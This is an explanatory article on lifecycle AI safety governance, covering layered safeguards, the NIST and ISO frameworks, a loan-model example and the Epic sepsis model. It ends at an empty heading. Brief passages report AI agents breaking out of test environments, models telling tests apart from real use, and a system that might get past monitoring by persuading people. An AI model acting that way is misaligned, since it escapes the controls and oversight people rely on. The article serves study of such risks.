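# Lifecycle approaches to AI safety and trustworthiness

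## The life of an AI system and the argument for many safeguards

A lifecycle approach to AI safety means managing an AI system's risks at every stage, from the first design decisions to retirement, and using what is learned at one stage to improve the others. The work falls to the company that builds the system, the organisations that use it, regulators, outside reviewers and the people its outputs affect. The approach borrows heavily from older fields such as nuclear power, aviation and medicine, where engineers have long assumed that no single device will prevent every accident.

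A safeguard is any measure that prevents, detects or limits harm. It can be technical, like a filter on a chatbot's answers, or organisational, like a manager's sign-off before release. The alternative to using many safeguards across a system's life is to look for one that is strong enough on its own, such as a training method that makes a model reliably harmless or a mathematical proof that it cannot do certain things. Whether many safeguards protect people better than one strong one is still an open question.

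### Stages and parties

The most widely adopted description of an AI system's life is in the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019, revised in 2023 and 2024) from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. It lists seven phases: plan and design; collect and process data; build or adapt a model; test and validate; deploy; operate and monitor; and retire. The phases often repeat and need not come in this order. For example, if a hospital notices errors in daily use, the developer may have to rework the data, and an organisation may retire a system at any point during operation. The Australian government's *AI system lifecycle* standard groups much the same work under three headings: discover, operate and retire.

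The OECD's list has no separate phase for changes to a system, because an updated system goes through building, testing and deployment again. The table below gives changes their own row because developers now alter many systems repeatedly while people are using them. A "provider" is the organisation that develops a system or puts it on the market, and a "deployer" is the organisation that uses it in its own work.

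| Stage | The work | Who mainly does it | A fault that can enter here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Choosing the purpose, the users and the limits of use | Provider, sometimes with affected people | The system aims at the wrong target |
| Data | Collecting, cleaning and labelling examples | Provider, data suppliers | The records leave out part of the population |
| Training | Building a model or adapting an existing one | Provider, or a deployer adapting another firm's model | Training rewards behaviour nobody wanted |
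| Evaluation | Testing abilities and behaviour before release | Provider, independent reviewers | The tests do not resemble real use |
| Release | Making the system available and setting terms of access | Provider, deployer, sometimes a regulator | A deployer adopts the system for an unsuitable task |
| Monitoring | Collecting and reviewing evidence from real use | Deployer, provider, users, regulator | Complaints arrive and nobody reads them |
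| Change | Updating the model, its data or the software around it | Provider, deployer | An update undoes an earlier repair |
| Retirement | Withdrawing the system and settling what happens to users, data and records | Provider, deployer | People lose a service they had come to depend on |

General-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, involve even more parties. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that drew on more than 100 experts, adds data suppliers, cloud companies and the websites that host downloadable models. These parties share little information with one another, which makes it hard for any of them to judge which risks are most likely. The OECD says in *Advancing accountability in AI* that each party is responsible for a system according to its role, the context and its ability to act. That principle is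 sensible, but in practice it leaves room for each party to believe that a given check was somebody else's job.

People affected by an AI system are in a weaker position. The OECD distinguishes "AI actors", who play an active part in the lifecycle, from "stakeholders", who include everyone the system affects. An applicant whom a lending program turns down is a stakeholder but not an actor, and usually has no say in anything the table lists. Some researchers want to give such people a say. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026), a doctoral thesis from Montréal, proposes a lifecycle for city planning systems in which residents take part at set checkpoints, from framing the problem to maintaining the system. The thesis also shows that the results can be inconclusive. When residents compared pictures from an image generator tuned to local preferences with those from the original, 700 judgements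 favoured the tuned version, 300 the original, and 1,100 neither.

AI governance documents also cover the stages unevenly. Researchers at MIT used a language model to sort a large collection of them by the OECD's lifecycle stages. The documents mention risks most often at deployment and operation, and less at data collection, so official attention tends to come after some faults are already in the system.

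### What "safe" and "trustworthy" mean

In *Engineering a Safer and More Secure World*, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson (2019) defines an accident as any undesired and unplanned event that results in a loss, such as injury, death, property damage, pollution or a failed mission. On this view, a system is safe to the extent that its makers and users keep such losses within limits they can justify for a stated use. The use matters because a model that is safe for drafting letters may be dangerous for setting drug doses.

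AI safeguards also have to account for losses that an attacker plans but the provider does not, as when someone tricks a chatbot into helping with a crime. The OECD's principle on safety therefore covers foreseeable misuse and other adverse conditions as well as normal use, throughout the system's life.

Trustworthiness is broader than safety. Robustness, security and safety together make up only one of the OECD's five principles for trustworthy AI. The others concern benefit to people and the planet, respect for law and human rights (including fairness and privacy), transparency, and accountability. The lending program might run for years without a breakdown or a data leak and still be untrustworthy if it turns down one group of applicants more often without good reason and gives them no way to challenge the result.

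### Two claims that need separating

People who favour a lifecycle approach usually make two claims. The first is that several safeguards protect better than one at any given moment. Engineers use the term defence in depth for arranging safeguards so that the failure of one does not by itself cause harm. The second is that safeguards go out of date, so somebody has to test and renew them for as long as the system runs. Part of the reason is drift, a change in a system's performance because its data, users or surroundings have changed.

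A company can accept the case for layering safeguards and ignore the case for renewing them, or the reverse. It could install five filters on the day of release and never look at them again, or rely on one filter and retest it every week. Evidence for layering is therefore not evidence for renewal, and a case in which one of them worked may show nothing about the other.

Defence in depth has a long history outside AI. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) traces it through nuclear reactor safety and cybersecurity, and finds similar approaches in aviation, chemical plants and biosecurity. In all these fields, failure has very serious consequences, the systems are complicated to design and run, and nobody can list all the threats in advance. The paper argues that advanced AI shares these features.

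The best-known picture of the idea comes from the psychologist James Reason (2000). His article on mistakes in medicine, *Human error*, compares an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but a hole in one slice usually does no harm because the next slice covers it. An accident happens when the holes in many slices line up for a moment and a hazard passes through all of them. Some holes come from "active failures", which are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the patient or system. Others come from "latent conditions", which are weaknesses that designers and managers built in earlier, perhaps years before anyone noticed. Reason wrote that nearly every accident involves both.

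The picture became very popular. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes a safety expert who watched six conference speakers in a row show it. People who borrow the picture tend to forget that Reason said the holes continually open, shut and shift, unlike those in real cheese. An inspection on Monday is therefore weak evidence of safety on Friday, so the second claim was part of the picture from the start.

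Leveson's account of accidents moves further from the idea of barriers. *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk* (2004) argues that traditional safety analysis looks for chains of failures in a fixed design, and so copes badly with software errors, complex human decisions and pressures inside organisations. Her alternative, set out in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, treats safety as a problem of control. Managers, regulators, operators and software all limit what a system may do, and accidents follow when those limits are missing or unenforced. Leveson was applying the older socio-technical view to safety. For AI, that view means treating the software, its users and the organisations around it as one system.

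Suppose the lending program scores applicants exactly as its specification requires, and a member of staff reviews every refusal. The bank then sets a target that leaves thirty seconds for each review. The reviewer follows the rules and the manager meets the target, yet the bank wrongly refuses applicants every day. Leveson, quoted in the trade magazine Control, says accidents of this type occur "even though nothing failed". She concluded that industry relies too much on redundancy, meaning spare or duplicate protections. In the bank's case, a second reviewer with the same thirty seconds would not have helped the applicants much.

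This is an objection to the first claim, at least in its simple form, but the same theory strongly supports the second. MIT lecture notes on Leveson's model describe how organisations migrate towards high risk under pressure to cut costs and raise output. According to the notes, most major accidents come at the end of such a slow migration.

*A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* classes the Swiss cheese model among the "chain-of-event" models and warns that an analyst's choice of model shapes what an investigation finds. An investigator using Reason's model will look for the barrier that failed, while one who follows Leveson will ask who had authority over the system and what information reached them.

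### The arithmetic of layers

The case for layering looks overwhelming in its simplest form. Take 10,000 dangerous faults and a safeguard that misses 10% of them. With that safeguard alone, 1,000 faults get through. Add two more that each miss 10%, and assume that the three are independent, so that a miss by one makes a miss by another no more likely. The share that all three miss is then

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%,

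which comes to 10 faults out of 10,000.

Now suppose that in 2% of cases a shared cause defeats all three safeguards together. Perhaps all three depend on the same mistaken assumption about how people will use the system. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. It accounts for 200 of the 10,000 faults straight away. Each safeguard still misses 10% overall, so it must miss another 800 of the remaining 9,800, or about 8.2%. The chance that all three miss one of those by coincidence is about 0.054%. The total is

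0.02 + 0.98 × (0.08 ÷ 0.98)³ ≈ 0.0205, or about 2.05%.

About 205 faults get through, roughly twenty times the 10 in the first calculation, and almost all of them come from the shared cause. Three layers are still much better than one, but a fourth with the same weakness would reduce the share of faults that get through only to about 2.00%. A single safeguard that missed 1% of faults would do better than all these layers together, though much worse than three independent layers.

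Testing the safeguards one at a time would not reveal the difference between the two situations, because each safeguard misses 10% in both calculations. Only a test of all the safeguards together, or an accident, would reveal it.

Dung and Mai (2025) explain in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that ten independent techniques that each fail one time in ten would all fail together once in ten billion. If their failures coincide perfectly, however, the chance of disaster stays at one in ten. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in the systems' abilities. They tentatively concluded that many of the techniques share weaknesses, though with notable variation. Their analysis is theoretical and includes no measured failure rates. It also leaves out pre-release evaluation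 and organisational measures, which they consider promising additions because these measures differ so much from the training and design methods in the comparison.

The best argument for spreading safeguards over a system's life is probably that safeguards at different stages, such as a training method and a hospital's complaints desk, are unlikely to fail for the same technical reason. They can still fail for the same organisational reason, since a rushed launch can both shorten the testing and leave the complaints desk without staff.

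Examples of several safeguards failing from a common cause are easy to find. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* describes an accident with a nuclear bomb that had four safety mechanisms. One event defeated several of them, and only the last held. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) examines a newer example, in which similar AI models write a program, defend it and test it. The other models tend to overlook the flaws that the first tends to introduce, because they all learned from much the same material. The paper also cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as judge favours models that resemble it. A company that has one model check another may therefore get less protection than it would from an independent safeguard.

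Attackers are another common cause. In Reason's picture the holes line up by chance, whereas a determined attacker looks for a path through every slice. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, expects capable AI systems to do the same. *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026) reports his argument that cybersecurity and human monitoring remain necessary but cannot be the only safeguards, since a system with goals of its own might get past them by persuading a person to help. If he is right, the independence assumed in the first calculation becomes harder to achieve as systems improve.

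Designers still have reason to use layers of safeguards. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of systems that learn to predict their surroundings, recommends that safeguards draw on partly separate observations, models and authority, so that one corrupted sensor or mistaken belief does not defeat them all. The survey adds that an alarm is useful only if it reaches a person or system with the power to intervene in time.

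### The arithmetic of time

The second claim rests on a different sum. Suppose that each update to a system carries a 2% chance of introducing a serious fault, and that the updates are independent of one another. The chance of getting through 50 updates without a serious fault is 0.98 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 36%. So

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64,

and the chance of at least one serious fault is about 64%. At one update a week, that is roughly a year's work. The 2% is only an illustration, but the pattern holds for any small risk that people take often enough.

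If a check before each update catches nine faulty updates in ten, the risk per update drops to 0.2% and the risk over 50 updates to about 10%. This assumes that the check stays as good as it was. If it catches only half of the faulty updates from the middle of the year on, the yearly risk rises to about 26%, even though no safeguard has been removed.

Checks on AI systems can decline in the same way. In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer. The adjusted models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard tests stayed close to those of more reliable models. A provider that relied on those tests would have approved the change. Bengio and colleagues also note that models now distinguish tests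 from real use more often, so an evaluation can become less useful even if no one changes it.

*Towards Safe World Models* describes a remedy called an "update gate", where developers recheck the assumptions behind earlier safeguards before releasing a new version. Layers of safeguards are useful only while those assumptions hold, and any update can make one of them false.

### What the International AI Safety Report found

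The most thorough public assessment of layered safeguards for general-purpose AI is the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Its position has shifted a little since the first edition (2025), which called defence in depth helpful but unlikely to be sufficient on its own.

In November 2025, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) published the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. They described four layers of protection: safeguards in training, safeguards in the product that people use, monitoring after release, and society's capacity to absorb and recover from harm. They judged that combining the layers strengthens protection. They also collected evidence that individual safeguards often fail. One study gathered more than 60,000 successful "prompt injections", inputs that an attacker writes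 to get around a model's safeguards. Developers' own figures for major models released between April 2024 and July 2025 showed that attackers succeeded about half the time when they had ten tries.

If the ten tries were independent, a success rate of one half would correspond to about 7% for each try. Even a safeguard that stops 93 of every 100 attempts would therefore fail about half the time against someone who tries ten times. Layering safeguards does not fully solve the problem either, since the update cites research in which attackers broke through several layers by designing an attack for each one.

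The 2026 report repeats the recommendation but warns that "no combination of safeguards is perfectly reliable". It also describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that tests before release often fail to predict how a system will behave in the world. Its example of successful layering is protection against infectious disease, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing do far more together than any of them does alone. The comparison is somewhat generous to AI, because a vaccine and a mask work by entirely different means, while two filters trained on similar data may not. The report also suggests that defence in depth may do less against what it calls systemic risks, such as widespread job losses, which can come from AI systems that work exactly as intended.

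Neither document can establish how much protection the layers give in practice. The November update concludes that the overall effectiveness of current measures "remains uncertain" and attributes this partly to a lack of shared ways to measure it. It also points to a weakness in the feedback that a lifecycle approach depends on. An OECD analysis of 20 organisations found that few systematically check whether their documented controls match what happens in the real world. Other research found that even leading firms often have no system for connecting incidents to their safety documentation.

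Bengio has since become gloomier. In July 2026, as co-chair of a separate United Nations scientific panel, he said that science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Two months later, after AI agents had broken out of their test environments, he told the Security Council that the leading companies offer "no convincing technical solutions" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). He is an interested party, since he is developing an alternative to those companies' AI designs. But his complaint is consistent with the evidence in the reports he chaired, which is that layering safeguards is well founded as a principle but there are hardly any measurements of how well it works for AI.

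### Questions to put to a case

Without such measurements, the best evidence comes from systems that went wrong or nearly did. Cases from a hospital, a city government and an AI laboratory seem to have little in common, so it helps to ask the same questions about each.

The safeguards people relied on often differ from those listed in the official documents. Identifying the ones they relied on shows whether there were several layers of protection or only one.

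The remedy for a fault depends on the stage at which it arose. A fault in the choice of target needs a different remedy from a fault in an update, even if the two look identical to the person harmed.

When a flaw is found long after it arose, every check in between missed it. If an outside researcher, a journalist or an injured person found it, the provider's own safeguards had probably failed together.

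A company can repair a fault without changing the process that let it through. The second claim depends on people changing that process as well.

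## Voluntary frameworks: the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001

The OECD's list of lifecycle stages does not specify who should check what, or when to stop. Two documents from 2023 offer more help. The NIST AI Risk Management Framework is a free guide from a US government agency, and ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard against which auditors can certify an organisation. Both are voluntary, although some laws now contain similar duties.

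### The NIST framework

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops measurement methods and technical standards in the United States. It wrote the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) because Congress asked for it in a 2020 law. More than 240 organisations contributed over 18 months, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* resource page.

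The NIST framework divides the work into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Governing means setting policies, assigning responsibility and getting senior people to take the risks seriously, and it applies at every stage. The other three usually concern one system at a time. Staff map a system by identifying what it is for, who will use it, whom it may affect and how it could do harm. They then measure those risks through tests and tracking. To manage the risks, they decide which to reduce, avoid, transfer or accept, and respond when something goes wrong. Staff are meant to repeat this work, so they map the system again when they discover a harm in daily use.

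NIST breaks the functions into 72 smaller outcomes, such as having a process for retiring AI systems safely. The organisation chooses how to achieve each outcome, but NIST recommends that the people who check a model should not be the people who build or use it. This separation removes one common cause of failure, but two teams in the same company can still easily work from the same faulty data.

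The aim of all this is a trustworthy system, which NIST describes by seven characteristics:

- It does its intended job correctly and consistently.
- It does not endanger life, health, property or the environment.
- It withstands attacks and recovers from mishaps.
- Somebody answers for its results, and information about it is open to the people who deal with it.
- Users can find out how it works and what its outputs mean.
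- It protects personal information.
- It treats people fairly, and its makers keep harmful bias in check.

NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI. These characteristics can conflict. If a bank has little data about a group of customers, techniques that protect their privacy may make a model less accurate for them, which affects fairness. According to NIST, analysis can reveal such a trade-off but not how to resolve it.

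NIST sets no limit on acceptable risk. It says organisations should follow any limits in law or in their industry's rules, and otherwise define a reasonable one themselves. It also says development and deployment should stop if severe harm is occurring, significant harm is imminent or catastrophic risks are present, until the organisation can manage the risk. However, the organisation itself usually judges whether it has reached that point.

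A profile adapts the framework to a particular setting. A hospital and a bank would use the same four functions but concentrate on different outcomes. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page lists a generative AI profile from July 2024 and an April 2026 concept note for a critical infrastructure profile.

NIST is revising the framework. *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), a guide from a website that sells compliance templates, traces the revision to the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which directed NIST to remove language about misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. In December, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI ("super intelligence") Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), a US bank regulator, explains that the federal government now uses this term for the technologies it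 used to call AI, so the new name does not limit the framework to superhuman systems. Under NIST's numbering rules, a new first digit means a major revision, but the draft's accompanying diagram still shows the same four functions.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and its certificates

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces it unchanged as an Indian standard. It covers the organisation rather than any single AI system. A "management system" here means the policies, roles and processes an organisation uses to pursue its objectives. ISO uses the same structure in its standards for quality and security.

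The clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 follow the plan-do-check-act cycle. In the planning stage, top management adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities. Staff assess the risks, and separately assess how each system could affect individuals, groups and society. They then choose controls, and designated managers approve the plan and accept the remaining risk. In the "do" stage, the organisation runs these processes and keeps records. In the "check" stage, it carries out monitoring, internal audits and a management review. In the "act" stage, it corrects any failure to meet the standard and considers whether it also needs to remove the cause.

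An annex to ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 controls. One group covers the lifecycle, from requirements and design records through testing and deployment to monitoring and event logs. Retirement has no heading of its own. Another group covers the source, quality and preparation of data. As Davies explains in *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, an organisation that wants certification must follow the main clauses. It can, however, leave out a control in the annex if it records its reasons.

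The organisation also decides how much of itself the management system covers, which may be a single department. The standard defines effectiveness as the extent to which an organisation carries out its plans and gets the planned results, so a bank with a bad plan would count as effective if it did both.

ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) sets rules for certifiers. According to iTeh, a distributor of standards, they cover the first audit, later surveillance, recertification, the suspension or withdrawal of a certificate, and how to calculate the length of an audit. National accreditation bodies supervise the certifiers. BSI describes itself on its *ISO/IEC 42001* page as the first certifier that UKAS, the British accreditation body, approved for that standard. BSI also sells training and pre-certification assessments. As is normal in this business, the organisation under audit pays the auditor.

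An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate means that an auditor sampled evidence and found that the management system met the standard, within the scope the organisation had chosen. It does not mean that the auditor tested the organisation's models or agreed with its idea of acceptable risk. Genesys, which sells customer-service software, says on its *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* page that certification demonstrates that a company applies the standard's principles and controls. That is accurate, but a buyer reading quickly could take it as a claim about the software.

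### One loan model under both

The bank with the lending program, discussed earlier, could use both documents from the start. Its model would recommend approving or refusing each application, and a staff member would review every refusal. Neither document prescribes job titles or exact forms, so the signatures and triggers below are one reasonable way to supply those details.

| Stage | What the bank writes down | Who signs | What triggers a review or a withdrawal |
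|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Purpose, limits of use, people affected, highest acceptable error rate | Head of lending | A proposal to use the model for another kind of loan |
| Data | Sources, cleaning, groups missing from the records | Data manager | A new supplier or a newly discovered gap |
| Training and evaluation | Versions of code and data, test results | A validation team that did not build the model | An error rate above the limit |
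| Release | Remaining risks and the plan for dealing with them | A senior manager who can refuse | A condition of the approval no longer holds |
| Monitoring | Decisions, complaints, successful appeals, monthly error rates | The model's owner in the lending department | Drift or a cluster of complaints; serious harm suspends the model |
| Change | What changed and which tests staff repeated | Validation team and senior manager | A failed test, after which the bank restores the old version |
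| Retirement | Reason, replacement, treatment of open applications, how long to keep records | Senior manager | A late claim from a refused applicant reopens the file |

Now suppose there is a fault in the data. The bank knows who repaid a loan only among people it lent to, and for years it refused most self-employed applicants. Its test set of 10,000 past borrowers contains just 300 of them. The model misjudges 5% of the other 9,700 borrowers and 20% of the self-employed, so the total is

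485 + 60 = 545 errors, or 5.45%.

The model passes the bank's 6% limit, the validation team signs, and the senior manager approves the release. But the training data and the test data come from the same records, so the test has the same weakness as the model it is supposed to check.

The validation team could have caught the problem by calculating the error rate for each group. NIST says only that accuracy measurements "may include" such a breakdown, although it asks elsewhere in the framework for an evaluation of fairness and bias. Even then, the bank chooses which groups to compare, and it would probably think of sex and ethnicity before self-employment.

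Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, a paper on how AI changes software development, expresses this kind of approval as a formula. A version c of the system passes if

mⱼ(B(c), D) ≤ τⱼ for every j,

where B(c) is the system's behaviour, D is the test data, each m is something the organisation measures, and each τ is the limit for that measure. The bank had one measure, overall error, and one limit, 6%. A second measure for self-employed applicants with the same limit would have blocked the release. The formula is only as protective as the list of measures and the data behind them, and people choose both long before anyone runs the test.

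Drift can also take a system past its limits, as Alenezi points out. Suppose the self-employed grow from 3% of applicants to 10%. If the model goes on making the same proportion of mistakes in each group, its overall error rate becomes

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%.

That is above the limit, so the monthly check should trigger a review, as long as the bank can find out which decisions were wrong. The bank can't easily do this for refused applicants, because nobody learns whether they would have repaid.

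In this example, a complaints clerk is the first to notice, eight months after release, that a large share of successful appeals come from self-employed people. The fault arose in the data. The bank relied on a test and a signature to catch it, but the clerk found it during monitoring. To repair it, the bank gathers better data and retrains the model. Under the ISO standard, the bank should also ask why the test missed the fault, and would probably add employment type to the groups that the validation team must compare.

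### Uptake and evidence of effect

Both documents have spread. ISO/IEC 42001 now has a European edition as well as an Indian one, and iTeh's *Information technology* catalogue entry lists the 2026 Slovenian version of the European edition. Several certification companies compete to audit organizations against the standard. NIST's framework requires no registration, so its users are hard to count, and a company can claim to follow it after adopting only a few of its 72 outcomes.

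Evidence that either document makes AI systems safer is much harder to find. The section on effectiveness in NIST's framework lists what NIST describes as expected benefits. To measure the actual effect, researchers would need to compare harm at organisations that use a framework with harm at similar organisations that do not. No such comparison seems to exist for either document. It would also be difficult to carry out, because careful companies are more likely to seek a certificate and would look safer whether or not it helped.

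Research on the underlying engineering practices has a similar gap. Alenezi reviewed work on tracking data, models and code together throughout a system's life. The review concluded that the direction of the change is well established but its size remains "insufficiently quantified".

There is also little evidence comparing documents with practice. The OECD found that few of 20 organisations checked their documented controls against actual practice. Most therefore could not have known whether controls were missing, although the finding does not prove that any were.

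There is better evidence about which stages such schemes cover. Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools, Mark Frameworks*, examined an OECD catalogue that held 938 tools for trustworthy AI in July 2025. Of these, 24 were trust or quality marks, which are labels for systems or organisations that meet a scheme's criteria. The criteria mostly covered validation and monitoring, and seldom covered design or data collection. MIT's researchers found much the same imbalance in AI governance documents.

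Such a mark would have come too late for the bank's self-employed applicants, because an assessor who started at validation would have examined a test that the model had passed. Papademas and colleagues argue more generally that faults from the early stages may be too costly to fix by the time an audit finds them. They compare this to software security, where companies long focused on attacking finished programs to find weaknesses before they widely adopted the idea of designing for security.

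Papademas and colleagues also looked at whom the marks are for. The most common audiences were developers, data scientists and business leaders, and the marks were rarely aimed at regulators or the public. They take this as a sign that companies use the marks to police themselves. Their proposed remedies include impact assessments before development begins, independent audits, and links between voluntary marks and legal or contractual requirements.

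The study relies on the OECD's labels without rechecking them, and it counts what the schemes cover but does not measure whether systems that carry a mark do less harm. Its main finding does not directly apply to the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001, because both have provisions on design and data. Their weakness is that the organisation using them decides how demanding those provisions will be.

### The paperwork objection

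Critics of lifecycle governance say it certifies a process and can turn into paperwork while the system stays unsafe. The bank's loan model shows how this could happen without any dishonesty. Staff completed the forms and the model met its limit, yet the bank kept wrongly refusing one group of customers. Staff will face more pressure to choose convenient measures if a bonus or a launch date depends on the signature. Papademas and colleagues warn of a check-box mentality in which people deal with problems superficially at the end of development.

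The NIST AI Risk Management Framework warns that using it "alone will not lead to these changes or provide the appropriate incentives". The changes include accountability, clear roles and a suitable culture, which have to come from senior management.

Defenders reply that records make faults traceable and duties enforceable. The case for traceability is good. Once the clerk has noticed the pattern, the bank needs to know which version of the model made each decision and what data that version was trained on. Alenezi lists what an organisation must preserve to reproduce a past result: the code, the data, the definitions of the variables, the trained model, any prompts and the computing environment. Although these records did not prevent the harm, they let the bank find the self-employed people it refused, reconsider their applications and compensate them. Otherwise, the bank could correct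 the model for future customers but might never identify the earlier ones.

Enforcement depends on who can demand the records, and in the United States, banks have government examiners. In April 2026 three federal agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the new guidance as most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance, also announced in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) bulletin, covers ordinary loan-scoring models. For generative models and AI agents, the OCC has a separate framework that focuses examiners on testing, documentation and independent challenge. It suggests grading systems by the possible consequences of failure rather than by technical sophistication, so a simple program that can move money may need stricter controls than an advanced one that drafts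 memos. The wording is cautious, but an examiner can at least ask to see the test results and question the choice of groups.

When a software company has an ISO certificate but no such regulator, its certifier can suspend the certificate, and its customers can write the standard into their contracts. The people its product affects usually can do neither, and may not know that the records exist.

On present evidence, the critics have the stronger case about safety, since nobody has shown that adopting either document reduces harm. The defenders' argument holds when the organisation has recorded the right things and somebody with authority over the organisation reads them. Both documents help more with renewing safeguards than with layering them. They give an organisation regular occasions to review a system, but little help in finding out whether its safeguards would all fail for the same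 reason.

The 30-second reviews at the bank are a harder test than the faulty data. The time limit is a staffing target, so a bank that counts only model updates as changes would never review the limit. The log would show how short the reviews were, because it would record when each one started and ended. An auditor who checked only that a person had reviewed each refusal would miss the problem, because every file would be signed.

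## A sepsis alarm used in hundreds of US hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. About 1.7 million adults in the United States develop it each year, according to the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute notice *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*. The early signs, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, also occur in other illnesses, and there is no definitive test. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cite research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality.

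The Epic Sepsis Model is meant to warn of sepsis before a doctor would otherwise notice it, as a backup to the judgement of doctors and nurses. Its provider, Epic Systems, sells electronic record software that more than half of US hospitals use. The model uses vital signs, test results, medication orders and other details from a patient's record to calculate a new score between 0 and 100 every 15 or 20 minutes. It triggers an alert when the score reaches the threshold that the hospital has set.

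### Adoption on the vendor's figures

Epic built the first version from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems and reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing would have an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1.

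By 2021 Epic's sepsis prediction model had 170 customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. It came with software the hospitals already had, and federal rules were loose. Karandeep Singh chaired a University of Michigan committee on machine learning. He noticed that his health system had licensed the model but that nobody had independently validated it, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

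There had been one earlier check, with an Epic employee among the authors. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) examined 8,206 hospitalisations in Colorado and found an AUC of 0.73, better than the 0.62 of the hospitals' existing warning score. But the model reached its threshold a median of seven hours after staff had first drawn blood for a lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. This may be partly because the model did not run in emergency departments. Even so, the delay suggested that the alarm might be flagging cases doctors already suspected.

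### The Michigan count

Singh and his colleagues published their own validation in June 2021. It covered 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, the university's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The model's AUC was 0.63.

*Roughly 10% discrepancy in software sepsis prediction model, JAMA says*, from ACDIS, an association of hospital documentation specialists, reports that at a threshold of 6, the model generated alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations and missed 1,709 cases of sepsis. The remaining counts can be calculated by subtraction.

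| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that trigger an alert:

843 ÷ 2,552 ≈ 33%.

Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that turn out to be right:

843 ÷ 6,971 ≈ 12%.

A patient's chance of sepsis was 6.6% before any alert. An alert raised it to 12%, so staff would have to examine about eight patients with alerts to find one with sepsis. Without an alert, the chance fell only to 5.4%, which was little reassurance.

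A low predictive value is partly unavoidable when a condition is uncommon. Even if the model had caught 90% of cases with the same number of false alerts, only 27% of its alerts would have been correct. Frequent false alarms lead to alert fatigue, in which staff begin to ignore real alerts. Repeated alerts also add to the workload. According to Healthcare Innovation, clinicians who re-examined a patient every time the score passed the threshold would have had to evaluate 109 patients to find one who developed sepsis in the next four hours.

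### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the findings. As Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said that a threshold of 6 would suit a rapid response team willing to check many patients, but that ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. It also said that hospitals must tune the model before using it. Epic rejected the charge of secrecy, saying that customers can see the full formula.

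A higher threshold would have reduced the false alerts but missed more patients. It could not have changed the AUC, which is calculated across all possible thresholds. The threshold used, six, was also within the range of five to eight that Epic recommended.

Epic and the researchers cited the same 183 patients. The model had flagged them, and they had not received antibiotics within three hours of developing sepsis. Epic described them as people doctors might otherwise have missed, while the researchers pointed out that they were only 7% of all sepsis cases.

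The model and the doctors tended to miss the same patients, which makes the model less useful as a backup. According to Healthcare Innovation, 60% of the 1,709 patients the model missed still received timely antibiotics, which leaves about 684 who did not. The model had therefore flagged 183 of roughly 867 patients whose treatment was late, or 21%, compared with about 660 of 1,685 patients treated in time, or 39%. If staff were acting on the alerts at the time, this could explain part of the gap.

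### Predicting the doctor

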